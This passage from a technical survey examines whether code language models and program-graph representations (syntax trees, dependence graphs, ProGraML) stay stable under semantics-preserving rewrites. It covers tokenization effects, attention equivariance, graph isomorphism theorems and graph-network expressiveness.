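| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3, 6.7, 33) | Naming | 9.88% | 8.95% | 8.95% |
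| | Spacing | 8.36% | 8.71% | 6.26% |

For the spacing rules, the largest model in each family had at least 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its flip rate was between a sixth and a quarter lower. For the naming rules, the differences between sizes were not statistically significant.

The rewrites caused these flips, since nothing else changed. But the experiment does not show that tokenization is the reason, because an added space changes the text as well as how the tokenizer splits it. Any other small edit might flip a similar share of answers, since a single wrong token can make a generated program fail its tests.

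Li and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that tokenization contributes to these reactions. One is a comparison of programs where a rewrite changed how the tokenizer split some name with programs where it did not. For example, Llama-3 splits `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, but `sorted_lst` into `sorted` and `_lst`. Among the three largest models, naming rules flipped between 10.6% and 11.2% of answers when the split changed, and still flipped between 6.6% and 8.1% when it did not. This is only a correlation, because programs with long, unusual names are more likely to fall into the first group and may be harder for other reasons.

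The other evidence comes from the hidden states of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers compared the hidden state at the last token of each altered stretch of code before and after the rewrite. The cosine similarity was almost zero at the input, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the output, much like the curves that Yin and colleagues found for renamed functions. The similarity starts low because different tokens have different vectors. Its rise shows that the model learned to undo much of the difference.

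For two rules, one that turns `()` into `( )` and one that turns `).` into `) .`, the similarity stayed low even in the middle layers. Li and colleagues connect these cases with high flip rates. The first rule is among the three that they single out as most harmful, apart from the two broadest rules, but the second is not. Their study also compared the hidden states without altering them. A direct test would be to copy the middle-layer states from the original program into the run on the rewritten one and check whether the original answer returns.

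### Changing the split and nothing else

A tokenizer splits a string in one way, but its vocabulary usually allows many others. A researcher can feed the model one of these other splits, which changes the tokens without changing any character of the program. This isolates the effect of tokenization, whereas adding a space also changes the text.

Zheng and colleagues tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks, most of them not about code, with the text split at random into smaller pieces than usual. Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%. When they split the text into single characters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. None of the models had trained on text split this way.

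In one test, Llama-3.1 had to choose the right description of a piece of code from four options, for 4,800 pieces in six programming languages. Its accuracy rose from 68.6% with the normal tokens to 82.9% when the code was split into single characters. So tokenization matters here because the usual split can hide information that the model could use, not because models cannot cope with unfamiliar splits.

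Models that had only been trained to predict text responded to character-level input with garbled words, such as "haviin". Zheng and colleagues think these models treated the odd tokens as spelling mistakes and imitated them. After training on instructions and responses, the same families of models answered fluently.

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) looked for the same effect inside a model. They split programming prompts from HumanEval into tokens in different ways and measured how far the last token's hidden state moved from its position under the usual split. In OLMo-2-7B, the average displacement shrank during training in every layer they tracked except the last, where it grew. The last layer's states differ from the previous layer's only by a rescaling step, so the rescaling produces that growth.

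The displacement never reached zero, and the answers still varied. Jain and colleagues split the same HumanEval prompt into tokens in several ways and took the model's most probable output for each. Some splits led to correct programs that the model did not produce with the usual split. Since only the split differed, tokenization alone can change whether a model's program works. Zheng and colleagues' averages are consistent with this, because an average can stay high while individual answers change in both directions.

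Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained the 14 models of *TokSuite* with the same architecture, initialization and mix of data but a different tokenizer for each. They tested the models on simple questions altered with typing errors, lookalike characters and similar noise. The byte-level model and one with an unconventional tokenizer, TokenMonster, were substantially more robust than those with standard tokenizers. The questions were in natural languages, so the result is only suggestive for code.

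A tokenizer that matched the compiler's would discard spaces, so they could no longer affect the model's output. But `total` and `acc` would still be different tokens, and swapping the declarations would still change their order.

### Attention without positions ignores all order

Attention by itself doesn't use the order of the tokens. This follows from the formula. Put the vectors of a program's n tokens into a table X, with one row per token. An attention layer multiplies X by three learned tables to get Q = XW₁, K = XW₂ and V = XW₃. It then computes scores

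S = QKᵀ/√d,

where d is the width of K and Kᵀ is K with rows and columns exchanged. The entry in row i and column j controls how much token i takes from token j. A function called softmax turns each row of S into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output is

Y = softmax(S)V.

Now reorder the tokens. A table P of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each row and column, does this by multiplication, so the new input is PX. Then Q, K and V become PQ, PK and PV, and the new scores are

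S′ = PQ(PK)ᵀ/√d = PSPᵀ.

These are the old scores with their rows and columns in the new order. Softmax treats each row separately, so it gives P softmax(S)Pᵀ. Because PᵀP leaves a table unchanged, the new output is

Y′ = P softmax(S)PᵀPV = P softmax(S)V = PY.

So each token gets the same vector as before, in its new place. This is the equivariance defined earlier, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives this proof. The other parts of a standard transformer layer process each token's vector separately, so a whole stack of layers is also equivariant. Averaging the final vectors then gives the same embedding for every order of the tokens.

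That makes the model perfectly invariant to swapping the two declarations in `sum`, but also to swaps that break the function. If `i++` comes before `total += a[i]`, the loop reads `a[1]` to `a[n+1]`, so it misses the first element and runs one place further past the end than before. If `i` and `n` change places in the condition `i <= n`, it becomes `n <= i`, so the loop never starts for a non-empty array and the function returns 0. If the model uses the compiler's tokens, `sum` has 43 of them, which can be arranged in about 10⁴⁴ distinct orders. Most of these orders are not valid programs, but the model would give every order the same embedding.

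Transformers therefore add information about position. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the original design, each token's input is the sum f + t of a vector f for its content and a vector t for its place. Swapping the declarations moves the content vectors but not the place vectors, so the input becomes PF + T instead of P(F + T), where P is the reordering and F and T are the tables of content and place vectors. The proof then fails at its first step. In general, the output now depends on every reordering, including those that don't change what the program does.

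Newer designs often use the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. This makes some edits less disruptive, since adding a comment at the top of a file does not change the distances within the function below it. But swapping the declarations still brings `total` five tokens closer to its first use and moves `i` five tokens further from its own. A new name that takes two tokens instead of one also shifts everything after it.

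Models that write text also get order from causal attention, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the original `sum`, the hidden state at the declaration of `total` depends only on the function's first line and `int total`. After the swap, it also depends on `int i = 0;`. Tsai and colleagues prove that causal attention is not equivariant to reordering, even without place vectors. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) confirms this in practice. Causal models trained without place vectors did almost as well as ordinary ones, and the researchers could estimate a token's position from the hidden states. Models with unrestricted attention did not perform well without place vectors.

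Removing the place vectors from a standard language model would therefore not make it indifferent to order. The architecture either makes the model treat all orders alike or lets it react to any of them. The model has to learn from examples which reorderings are harmless, unless its designers build the dependences between statements into the attention. The derivation proves that a model can react to a harmless swap, but it does not show how strongly any trained model does so.

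### Predicting the next token rewards habits

During training, a language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Its loss for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

Names account for much of this loss. Suppose a model considers 1,000 names equally likely for a loop counter. Its loss is then log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, for each new counter. Now suppose half of the counters in the training data are named `i`. A model that gives `i` half of its probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other names has an average loss of only about 6 bits. A model that ignored naming habits would therefore predict worse, even though the choice of name does not affect what the program does.

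After a name has appeared, the loss rewards something closer to equivariance. A model lowers its loss by reusing that name, such as `acc` in the renamed `sum`, even if another name is more common elsewhere. So the training task favours common choices only where the program leaves a choice open, and it doesn't discourage equivariance in general.

Training data can't include every way of writing a program. If a function has three local names, each chosen from a list of 1,000 without repeats, there are 1000 × 999 × 998 = 997,002,000 ways to name them. At 43 tokens each, the length of `sum`, writing every version once would take about 43 billion tokens, nearly half of the 100 billion on which Altıntaş and colleagues trained each of their models. `sum` itself has four local names, counting its parameters, which gives about 994 billion versions. The training data contains only a tiny fraction of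 these, mostly the ones programmers prefer, and nothing in it marks two versions as the same program.

A perfect predictor of text would give equivalent versions of a program different probabilities, because people write some versions far more often than others. A model's estimate of how likely a program's text is should therefore vary between versions, although its prediction of whether the program has a bug should not. Ordinary next-token training does not require the model to separate the two.

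Li and colleagues tried to connect the flips they measured with habit. They used GitHub's search to count how often the original and rewritten forms of some spacing rules occur in public code, a major source of training data.

| Rewrite | Language | Original form | Rewritten form | Rewritten as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `).` to `) .` | Java | 78.9 million | 45,700 | 0.06% |
| `()` to `( )` | Java | 144 million | 195,000 | 0.14% |
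| `()` to `( )` | Python | 78.1 million | 71,700 | 0.09% |
| `.name` to `. name` | Java | 175 million | 45.9 million | 26% |
| `.name` to `. name` | Python | 107 million | 40.6 million | 38% |

In every case they counted, the rewritten form was rarer than the original. They suggest that this explains why the models react to all of the rules, and point to `( )`, which is very rare and among the most harmful. But adding a space after a dot is also among the three most harmful changes, and it produces one of the most common rewritten forms. That count may be high partly because the search includes English sentences in comments, where a space normally follows a full stop. Even so, the counts cannot establish that rarity causes the flips. Testing this would require training two copies of a model on data that differ only in how often the rewritten form occurs.

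### When a familiar name changes its meaning

Researchers can test how strongly a model relies on familiar coding patterns by giving it a program that contradicts them. For example, Python lets programmers reassign the names of built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `len` prints and `print` measures length, so printing the length of `x` requires `len(print(x))`.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested whether models account for swapped function names. They took 1,000 Python functions from GitHub and put a line before each one that swaps the names of two built-in functions. They then compared two completions of each function. The first was the original body, which is now wrong. The second was the same body with the two names exchanged, so that it does what the original did. A model that is equivariant to renaming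 should give the second a higher probability.

Every model scored in this way gave the wrong body a higher probability than the correct one on every function. The models included several sizes of GPT-3 and of Meta's OPT, and some that specialised in code. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the models were not merely uncertain. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, the larger models favoured the wrong body more strongly. The code models showed no clear improvement with size, apart from two versions of OpenAI's Codex.

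The researchers also showed both versions to chat models and asked which was correct. Anthropic's models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, in less than 4%. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies this as a case where a strong prior, an expectation learned in training, overrides the information in the prompt.

Newer models vary widely on this test. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) repeated it in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 1.65% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 2.80%, no better than GPT-3.5 in the original study. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1-nano to 14.35% but barely helped GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-r1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, reached 94.0% on a tenth of the test set.

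So failure on this test is not an inherent limit of text-based models. A model can overcome the habit by working through the consequences of the first line. DeepSeek-r1 is also nearly two years old. But this reasoning takes longer and costs more, and the habit may still determine the answer when a model must respond immediately.

Swapping operators gives similar results. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models programs in a small C-like language, with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of `+` and `-`, and another replaced the familiar operators and keywords with characters from an ancient script from the Caucasus. With the standard meanings, the best accuracy was about 90%. Changing the symbols or their meanings, or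 using more complex programs, cut accuracy by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points.

The unfamiliar script also introduced a possible confound, because tokenizers split its characters into several pieces, raising the median length of the human-written programs from 81 to 142 tokens. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using replacement symbols that are one token each. It also set an easier task, which was to predict whether a program runs or stops with an error such as division by zero, and which rule it breaks. The open coding models it tested still did especially badly with swapped or unfamiliar symbols, so the difficulty does not come only from longer or stranger token sequences.

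These experiments change what a symbol means, so they are harsher than renaming a local variable. `total` has no fixed meaning for a program to change, and `acc` is an ordinary name for the same thing. Experiments that remove meaningful names better measure how much models rely on the names of local variables. The swaps show that when a symbol's usual meaning conflicts with the stated rules, models can answer according to the usual meaning.

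## Do graph representations of a program really stay identical?

A program graph stays the same under a rewrite only if it records nothing that the rewrite changes. Graphs leave out some of the names, spacing and order that text records. Graphs of compiler code can ignore renaming, but a new helper function, dead code or even a swap that doesn't affect behavior can still change them. Researchers sometimes conclude that graphs leave out everything irrelevant. For example, *The Shortcomings of Code LLMs in Modeling Code Properties*, by Pyda, Nichols and Bhatele, describes graphs of compiler code as "insensitive to semantic-preserving code transformations". This claim is too broad, and the paper doesn't test it by rewriting programs.

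A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them, and both can carry labels. The nodes have no order, so two graphs can be identical even if a computer stores their nodes in different orders. Horwitz and Reps, in *The Use of Program Dependence Graphs in Software Engineering*, call two pieces of a program graph isomorphic if a one-to-one matching of their nodes preserves all edges and labels. A graph representation is therefore invariant to a rewrite if the graphs before and after it are isomorphic.

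### Five graphs of one function

The abstract syntax tree of `sum` has a node for the function, with the parameters and the body below it. The body has four children in a fixed order: two declarations, the loop and the return statement. The loop contains its condition and a block with two statements. The leaves of the tree hold names and constants. The tree omits spacing, comments and punctuation. In *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs*, Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues (2014) note that in C the declaration `int total = 0, i = 0;` usually gives the same tree as two separate declarations.

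The control-flow graph has a node for each statement and condition, plus an entry and an exit. An edge leads from each node to whatever can run next:

```
entry         -> total = 0
total = 0     -> i = 0
i = 0         -> i <= n
i <= n        -> total += a[i]     (if true)
total += a[i] -> i++
i++           -> i <= n
i <= n        -> return total      (if false)
return total  -> exit
```

A data-flow edge runs from a statement that sets a variable to a statement that may use that value, meaning that execution can get from the first to the second without setting the variable again.

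| Statement that sets a variable | Where its value may be needed |
|---|---|
| `total = 0` | `total += a[i]`, `return total` |
| `total += a[i]` | `total += a[i]` on the next pass, `return total` |
| `i = 0` | `i <= n`, `total += a[i]`, `i++` |
| `i++` | `i <= n`, `total += a[i]`, `i++` on the next pass |

The edge from `total = 0` to the return statement exists because the loop may not run at all.

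The program dependence graph keeps the data-flow edges and replaces the control-flow edges with control dependences, which link a condition to the statements whose execution it decides. Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren introduced it in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* to help compilers, since many optimisations run more efficiently on it. In `sum`, `total += a[i]` and `i++` are control dependent on the condition `i <= n`. The two declarations, the condition and the return statement are control dependent only on the entry. No edge joins the two declarations, so the graph doesn't record which comes first.

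The code property graph of Yamaguchi and colleagues merges a program's syntax tree, control-flow graph and dependence graph, which share a node for each statement and condition. Security researchers search it for patterns that indicate a flaw, which is how Yamaguchi and colleagues found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Each node from the syntax tree has a `code` property, which holds its operator or operand, and an `order` property, which holds its position among its siblings. Machine-learning researchers use the code analysis tool Joern to prepare their data, and Joern's *Exporting Graphs* explains how to export this graph and its components.

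A merged graph changes if any of its parts changes. The dependence graph inside a code property graph doesn't encode the order of the declarations, but the `order` property and the control-flow edges do.

### ProGraML's graph of compiler code

ProGraML builds its graph from a compiler's intermediate representation, the simplified code between source code and machine code. Most of its examples come from LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. For `sum`, a simplified version of the intermediate code looks like this after the compiler has done some tidying:

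```
start:  go to check
check:  t1 = phi(0 from start, t2 from body)
        i1 = phi(0 from start, i2 from body)
        c  = i1 <= n
        if c go to body, else go to end
body:   p  = address of a[i1]
        x  = load p
        t2 = t1 + x
        i2 = i1 + 1
        go to check
end:    return t1
```

The intermediate code gives every computed value its own name. A `phi` instruction selects a value based on where execution came from, so `t1` is 0 on the first pass and the previous value of `t2` afterwards.

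Cummins, Fisches and colleagues (2020), in *ProGraML*, build the graph in three stages:

1. They create a node for each instruction and draw control edges to the instructions that can run next. If there are several, the edges carry numbers.
2. They add a node for each variable and each constant. Data edges lead from these nodes to the instructions that use them, and from each instruction to the variable it produces. A number on each edge gives the operand's position, which distinguishes `a / b` from `b / a`.
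3. They add call edges from each call to the first instruction of the called function, and return edges from its last instructions back to the call.

In the graph, the body of `sum` becomes 11 instruction nodes, 9 variable nodes (including `a` and `n`), 2 constant nodes and 11 control edges. The function calls nothing, so the only call edge comes from a node that represents callers outside the file.

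The labels make the graph invariant to renaming. In *Deep Data Flow Analysis*, a later paper on the same system, Cummins, Leather and colleagues (2020) look up each node's starting vector by the instruction's name, such as `store`, or by the data type of the variable or constant. The programmer's names for local variables do not appear anywhere.

### Which edits change which graphs

The table shows whether each of eight edits to `sum` changes its graph representations. "Same" means that the graph is isomorphic to the original, labels included. Other entries give the differences. Nodes in the control-flow and dependence graphs are labelled with the text of their statements, as they usually are in drawings. The ProGraML column is based on the intermediate code before any optimisation.

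| Edit | Syntax tree | Control-flow graph | Dependence graph | Code property graph | ProGraML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a comment above the loop | same | same | same | line numbers | same |
| Rename `total` and `i` | names | names | names | names | same |
| Swap the two declarations | order | order | same | order | order |
| Turn `while` into `for` | loop structure | same | same | loop structure | extra jump |
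| Move the addition into a helper | extra nodes | extra nodes | extra nodes | extra nodes | extra nodes |
| Add `int unused = 7;` | extra nodes | extra nodes | extra nodes | extra nodes | extra nodes |
| Unroll the loop once | extra nodes | extra nodes | extra nodes | extra nodes | extra nodes |
| Repair: `<=` becomes `<` | operator | operator | operator | operator | kind of comparison, if recorded |

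No graph in the table stays identical under all seven harmless edits. Renaming changes the dependence graph but not ProGraML's graph, and the swap does the reverse.

Some entries depend on how a tool implements the graph. *Code Property Graph Specification 1.1*, by Yamaguchi, Lottmann and colleagues, describes the version that Joern uses today. Its syntax nodes store the exact code they represent and their position among their siblings. They may also store line and column numbers, so even adding a comment can change the graph. A separate field records whether a loop is a `while` or a `for`. Researchers can drop these fields before training a model, so the name "code property graph" alone doesn't tell us which rewrites leave a model's input unchanged. Similarly, the entries for `while` and `for` in the dependence graph assume that the loop's node holds only the condition `i <= n` and not the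 keyword.

Swapping the declarations changes ProGraML's graph because control edges join consecutive instructions even when neither depends on the other. Before optimisation, a compiler typically keeps each local variable in memory and writes its initial value with a `store` instruction. The first `store` writes zero to the variable that the function returns in the original, but to the variable that the loop condition reads after the swap. No matching of the two graphs' nodes can therefore preserve both the control edges and the data edges. The tidied code above has no `store` instructions, but its two `phi` instructions still have an order, which may follow that of the declarations.

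Source-level graphs can also change under semantics-preserving transformations. *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (2017), an early and much-cited design, starts from the syntax tree and labels each leaf token with its text. The tree's edges don't record the order of a node's children, so the paper adds an edge from each token to the next. Renaming a variable changes the labels, and swapping two independent statements changes the edges between tokens.

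These changes can affect a model's answers. Pei and colleagues reordered independent statements and found that a graph neural network broke invariance in 7% of cases when predicting function names. In an example from their conference slides, moving one independent line changed a graph network's summary of a function from "Run" to "Update". Edges between consecutive tokens could explain this, although the researchers don't isolate the cause.

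### What a compiler can remove

Compilers remove some of these differences while optimising. Clang, LLVM's compiler for C, translates a `for` loop with an extra jump before the increment, and a routine pass then merges the two blocks that the jump connects. Another pass, called inlining, copies a small helper's body back into the caller. Dead-code elimination deletes the unused variable. The two optimised versions may then have the same graph, but this depends on the compiler, its settings and the size of the helper.

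Unrolling is harder to undo. The unrolled loop checks the condition again after each addition:

```c
while (i <= n) {
    total += a[i]; i++;
    if (i <= n) { total += a[i]; i++; }
}
```

This version behaves exactly like the original, including the extra read, but adds to `total` in two places instead of one. Compilers often unroll loops and seldom do the reverse, so the difference may survive optimisation. Compiling code into a standard form can therefore keep its graph identical under more semantics-preserving rewrites, but not under all of them.

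### What the labels leave out

The rename and the repair of `sum` both change only the labels in the syntax tree, the control-flow graph and the dependence graph. Without labels, these graphs would be unaffected by the rename, but they would also be the same for the flawed and the repaired function, so no network could tell the two functions apart.

The labels have to drop names and keep everything else that affects behaviour. In LLVM, the instruction that compares two integers is always called `icmp`, and a separate field specifies the comparison, such as "less than" or "less than or equal". *Deep Data Flow Analysis* encodes the instruction by its name. If that description is taken literally, the flawed and repaired versions of `sum` have the same graph.

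Constants raise the same problem. Replacing `i++` with `i += 2` makes the function skip every other element, but in the tidied code it only changes the constant 1 to a 2 of the same type, so a label that holds only the type stays the same. The earlier *ProGraML* paper lists its graph as sensitive to operand values, so the encoding loses this information when it turns nodes into vectors. A tool can keep the value and still ignore names. Pyda and colleagues mention a successor, PerfoGraph, that adds "numerical awareness" to ProGraML.

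Cummins and colleagues designed ProGraML partly to keep information that older graphs of compiler code lost. One of these, CDFG, kept only the kind of each instruction, so it lost data types and the order of operands. Another, XFG, also lost the order of operands, so it treated `a / b` and `b / a` alike. Both graphs are more invariant than ProGraML's in the sense that more edits leave them unchanged, but some of those edits change what the program computes.

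### When two dependence graphs match

Horwitz, Prins and Reps proved in *On the Adequacy of Program Dependence Graphs for Representing Programs* (1988) that two programs with isomorphic program dependence graphs are strongly equivalent. *The Semantics of Program Slicing*, by Reps and Yang, explains that this means that from any starting state, either both programs diverge or both halt with the same final values for all variables. A program diverges if it runs forever or stops abnormally, for example by dividing by zero or using an out-of-range array index.

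Under this definition the flawed and the repaired `sum` are not equivalent, because when the array has `n` elements, the flawed version diverges and the repaired one halts. The C standard alone doesn't distinguish them, so this definition is more useful for security. But it treats all failures alike, so a function that reads one element past the end of an array is equivalent to one that reads ten elements past it, if both always fail on the same inputs.

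The proof compares the two programs from the innermost statements outwards. Matching graphs imply that the programs have the same statements, nested in the same way, though perhaps in a different order within each block. In a block, a data-flow edge always leads from an earlier statement to a later one, except when it carries a value from one loop iteration to the next. Because both programs have the same edges, each statement gets its inputs from the same places in both, so it computes the same values. Reps and Yang prove that if one program halts, matching statements compute the same sequence of values in both programs, not only the same final results.

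The theorem covers only a small language with assignments, `if` statements and `while` loops, whose expressions contain only constants and simple variables. The language has no functions, pointers or arrays, so `sum` falls outside the theorem. Horwitz and Reps refer to techniques for building dependence graphs of richer programs, and they describe an extension for programs with several functions, which adds nodes for each call and for each value passed in or out. The theorem's guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to these richer programs.

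The definition of equivalence also compares variables by name. If a program reports the final value of `total`, renaming it to `acc` gives a program that isn't strongly equivalent to the original. The theorem mainly covers changes of order.

The dependence graph also needs one more type of edge than the data and control dependences described so far. Consider these two programs:

```
Program A               Program B
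if p then x := 1        if q then x := 2
if q then x := 2        if p then x := 1
y := x                  y := x
```

If `p` and `q` are both true, `y` ends up as 2 in program A and 1 in program B. But the two programs have the same control dependences, and they have the same data-flow edges because either assignment to `x` may supply the value for `y`. The theorem holds because the graph also has "def-order" edges, which record which of two assignments comes first when both can reach the same use. This edge goes from `x := 1` to `x := 2` in program A and the other way in program B.

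Many later versions of the graph omit these edges. Yamaguchi and colleagues build their dependence graph from data and control dependences alone, so programs A and B have the same dependence graph and differ only in other parts of the code property graph. Pei and colleagues include an edge between any two instructions that write to the same place and must keep their order, so their graphs for A and B differ. Anyone who cites the 1988 theorem to justify a graph network should check which edges the network's graphs contain.

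### Why equal behaviour does not give equal graphs

The converse of the theorem is false, since programs that behave alike can have different dependence graphs. Horwitz and Reps give an example in which a program computes the area of a circle:

```
Old version                    New version
rad := 3                       if DEBUG then rad := 4
if DEBUG then rad := 4         else rad := 3
area := P * (rad * rad)        area := P * (rad * rad)
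```

The area is the same in both versions, whatever the value of `DEBUG`. But `rad := 3` depends on the condition only in the new version.

No computable graph representation could make both the theorem and its converse true. If programs had isomorphic graphs exactly when they behaved the same, comparing graphs would decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which Rice's theorem rules out.

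We can still reduce the number of equivalent programs with different graphs. Horwitz and Reps describe a variant of the dependence graph with extra nodes where values from different branches meet, much like the `phi` instructions above. An algorithm that groups statements on this variant detects that the two versions output the same area, but comparing ordinary dependence graphs does not.

A dependence graph can also define a result for a program that never halts, if the program never uses the value it gets stuck computing. Cartwright and Felleisen (1989), in *The Semantics of Program Dependence*, treat the graph as a program in its own right and ask what it computes. Their example is `y := 1; x := e; x := 2`, where evaluating `e` never finishes. Run in order, the program never halts. If we follow only the dependences, nothing needs the value of `e`, so the result is `y = 1` and `x = 2`.

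An out-of-bounds read whose value is immediately overwritten would behave like `e`. The read has its own node in the graph, but no path leads from it to the function's result, so an analysis that follows edges backwards from the result would never reach the flaw.

### Why the numbering of the nodes doesn't matter

Even if two versions of a program have the same graph, a computer may store the nodes in a different order for each. A graph neural network still gives the same output, because it combines nodes with operations such as addition, which don't depend on order.

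The network starts with a vector h for each node, which it looks up from the node's label. In each round, every node receives a message from each neighbour and updates its vector:

h′(v) = U( h(v), Σ M(h(w), e) )

The sum runs over all nodes w with an edge e into v. The learned functions M and U are the same at every node. After the last round, the network adds up all the node vectors to get one vector for the whole program.

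Renumbering the nodes doesn't change their labels, so each node starts with the same vector. Its neighbours and edges are also the same, so it receives the same messages, perhaps in another order. Their sum is therefore the same, and so is the node's new vector. The same is true in every round, and the final sum over all nodes doesn't depend on their order either.

Let the matrix H hold the node vectors, one per row, and let the matrix A have a 1 in row v and column w if an edge leads from w to v, and a 0 otherwise. Adding up the neighbours' vectors gives AH. If a permutation matrix P renumbers the nodes, the sum becomes (PAPᵀ)(PH) = PAH, by the same algebra as for attention without positions.

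Unlike attention, the network receives the program's structure through A, so it doesn't treat all orders of the program alike. Swapping the two declarations in `sum` leaves the dependence graph unchanged, so it only renumbers A and the output is exactly the same. Moving `i++` before `total += a[i]` removes the data-flow edge from `i = 0` to `total += a[i]`, because `i++` now sets `i` first. The network then receives a different graph and can give a different output.

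ProGraML's network works in nearly the same way, except that it averages the messages instead of adding them, and scales each message by a learned function of the edge's number so that it can distinguish the first operand from the second. Cummins and colleagues use 30 rounds, so a node's final vector can depend only on nodes within 30 edges of it. For this reason, they left out of training all graphs for which a traditional analysis needs more than 30 steps.

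The network is guaranteed to give the same answer only when the graph's nodes are renumbered. If a rewrite changes the graph itself, the network may give a different answer, and it has to learn from examples which changes are harmless, as a text-based model does.

### Different graphs that look alike to the network

Message passing has a known limit, described by a procedure called colour refinement, or the Weisfeiler–Leman test. As *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) explains, every node starts with a colour that stands for its label. In each step, a node gets a new colour based on its old colour and its neighbours' colours, counting repeats. The steps continue until the colours stop separating any more nodes. Two graphs that end up with different collections of colours can't be isomorphic, but graphs with the same collection may still differ.

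A round of message passing works much like a round of colour refinement, but with vectors instead of colours. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that if a network of this kind gives two graphs different vectors, colour refinement separates them too. The paper also shows that the network can separate every pair of graphs that colour refinement separates, if it has enough layers and different collections of messages always give different results.

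The limit can affect programs. Here are two lines of Python, each of which moves the values of six variables around:

```python
a, b, c, d, e, f = b, c, a, e, f, d
a, b, c, d, e, f = b, c, d, e, f, a
```

If the first line is run repeatedly, every variable returns to its starting value after three passes, while the second line takes six. If each variable is a node with an edge to the variable that receives its value, the first line gives two rings of three nodes and the second gives one ring of six. If the labels contain no names and all variables have the same type, all nodes start with the same colour. Each node has one incoming and one outgoing edge, and both neighbours have that same colour, so the colours never change and both graphs end with six nodes of one colour. A message-passing network must therefore give both graphs the same output, however long it is trained.

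Real program graphs are seldom this symmetrical. Control edges, operand numbers and different instruction types would usually make the two graphs distinguishable. Horwitz and Reps note that the labels and def-order edges of a dependence graph put the edges into each node in a definite order, so an ordinary search can quickly check whether two slices (the parts of a graph that can affect one chosen statement) match. In the example, a search that started at `a` and followed the edges would return to `a` after three steps in one graph and six in the other.

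Marking one node gives the network a similar advantage. If `a` has a special label, colour refinement gives the other nodes different colours according to their distance from `a`. In the graph with two rings, the mark never affects the second ring, so the two graphs get different colours. The networks in *Deep Data Flow Analysis* use such a mark to indicate the statement where an analysis starts, not to get around this limit.

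The way a network combines messages can further limit which graphs it can tell apart. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains that an average loses the number of neighbours and a maximum loses how often each message occurs. For example, a value that feeds two identical additions and a value that feeds three would receive the same average message back from them, but different sums. ProGraML's network takes averages, so it can fail to separate some graphs that colour refinement separates. Different messages can also have the same sum, as with 1 + 3 and 2 + 2. But if each colour has its own position in the vector, the sum counts the neighbours of each colour and loses nothing.

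More powerful networks assign colours to pairs or triples of nodes instead of single nodes. Each increase in group size lets them distinguish more graphs, but the computation required grows quickly. The average graph in the data that Cummins and colleagues collected for *Deep Data Flow Analysis* has 581 nodes, which form 337,561 ordered pairs and about 196 million ordered triples, counting those that repeat a node. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, none of the more powerful methods has replaced the plain sum in routine use.

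## Do program graphs make predictions more accurate or more stable?

Program graphs make some predictions more accurate, especially those about how fast a program will run. There is much less evidence that they make predictions more stable, because most comparisons of graphs and text use only unmodified programs. When researchers rewrite the programs, models that combine a graph with text still change many of their answers.

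### Graph networks against text-based models

Pyda and colleagues compared graph networks with text-based models on two tasks. In the first, device mapping, the model predicts whether a small program called a kernel will run faster on a computer's main processor or its graphics card. The data come from 256 kernels written in the OpenCL language, with their running times on an Intel processor and on NVIDIA and AMD graphics cards. In the second, the model predicts which of 104 algorithms a C++ program implements, using POJ-104, a collection of about 500 programs for each algorithm.

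The graph networks were tiny, with one or two rounds of message passing, and learned from syntax trees or from ProGraML's graphs of compiler code. The five text-based models came from the StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder families and had 164 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers replaced each text-based model's next-token prediction head with a classifier and fine-tuned the whole model on the task.

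The ProGraML networks were more accurate than every text-based model on both tasks and had several orders of magnitude fewer parameters. Their lead was large on device mapping and small on algorithm classification.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because the ProGraML networks used the compiler's intermediate code while the text-based models used the source code. Some of the networks' lead may come from information the compiler computed, such as the type of every value. Giving a text-based model the same intermediate code as text would have tested this.

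The device-mapping data are also small. The 256 kernels yield 680 compiled examples, and the researchers used a tenth of their data for testing. With about 68 test examples, each one accounts for about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Fitting a model with 7 billion parameters to the other few hundred examples is difficult, whatever it learned about code in pretraining.

Pyda and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the language models had already learned from large amounts of code, while the graph networks were trained from scratch. That difference should favour the language models, so it can't explain why the graph networks did better. However, the researchers describe a systematic search for good training settings only for the graph networks, which favours them. The text-based models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

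The researchers also measured how well each model's embeddings group programs with the same label, using the silhouette score. For a program x, let a be its average distance to the other programs with its label, and b its average distance to the programs of the nearest other label. The score is

s(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b).

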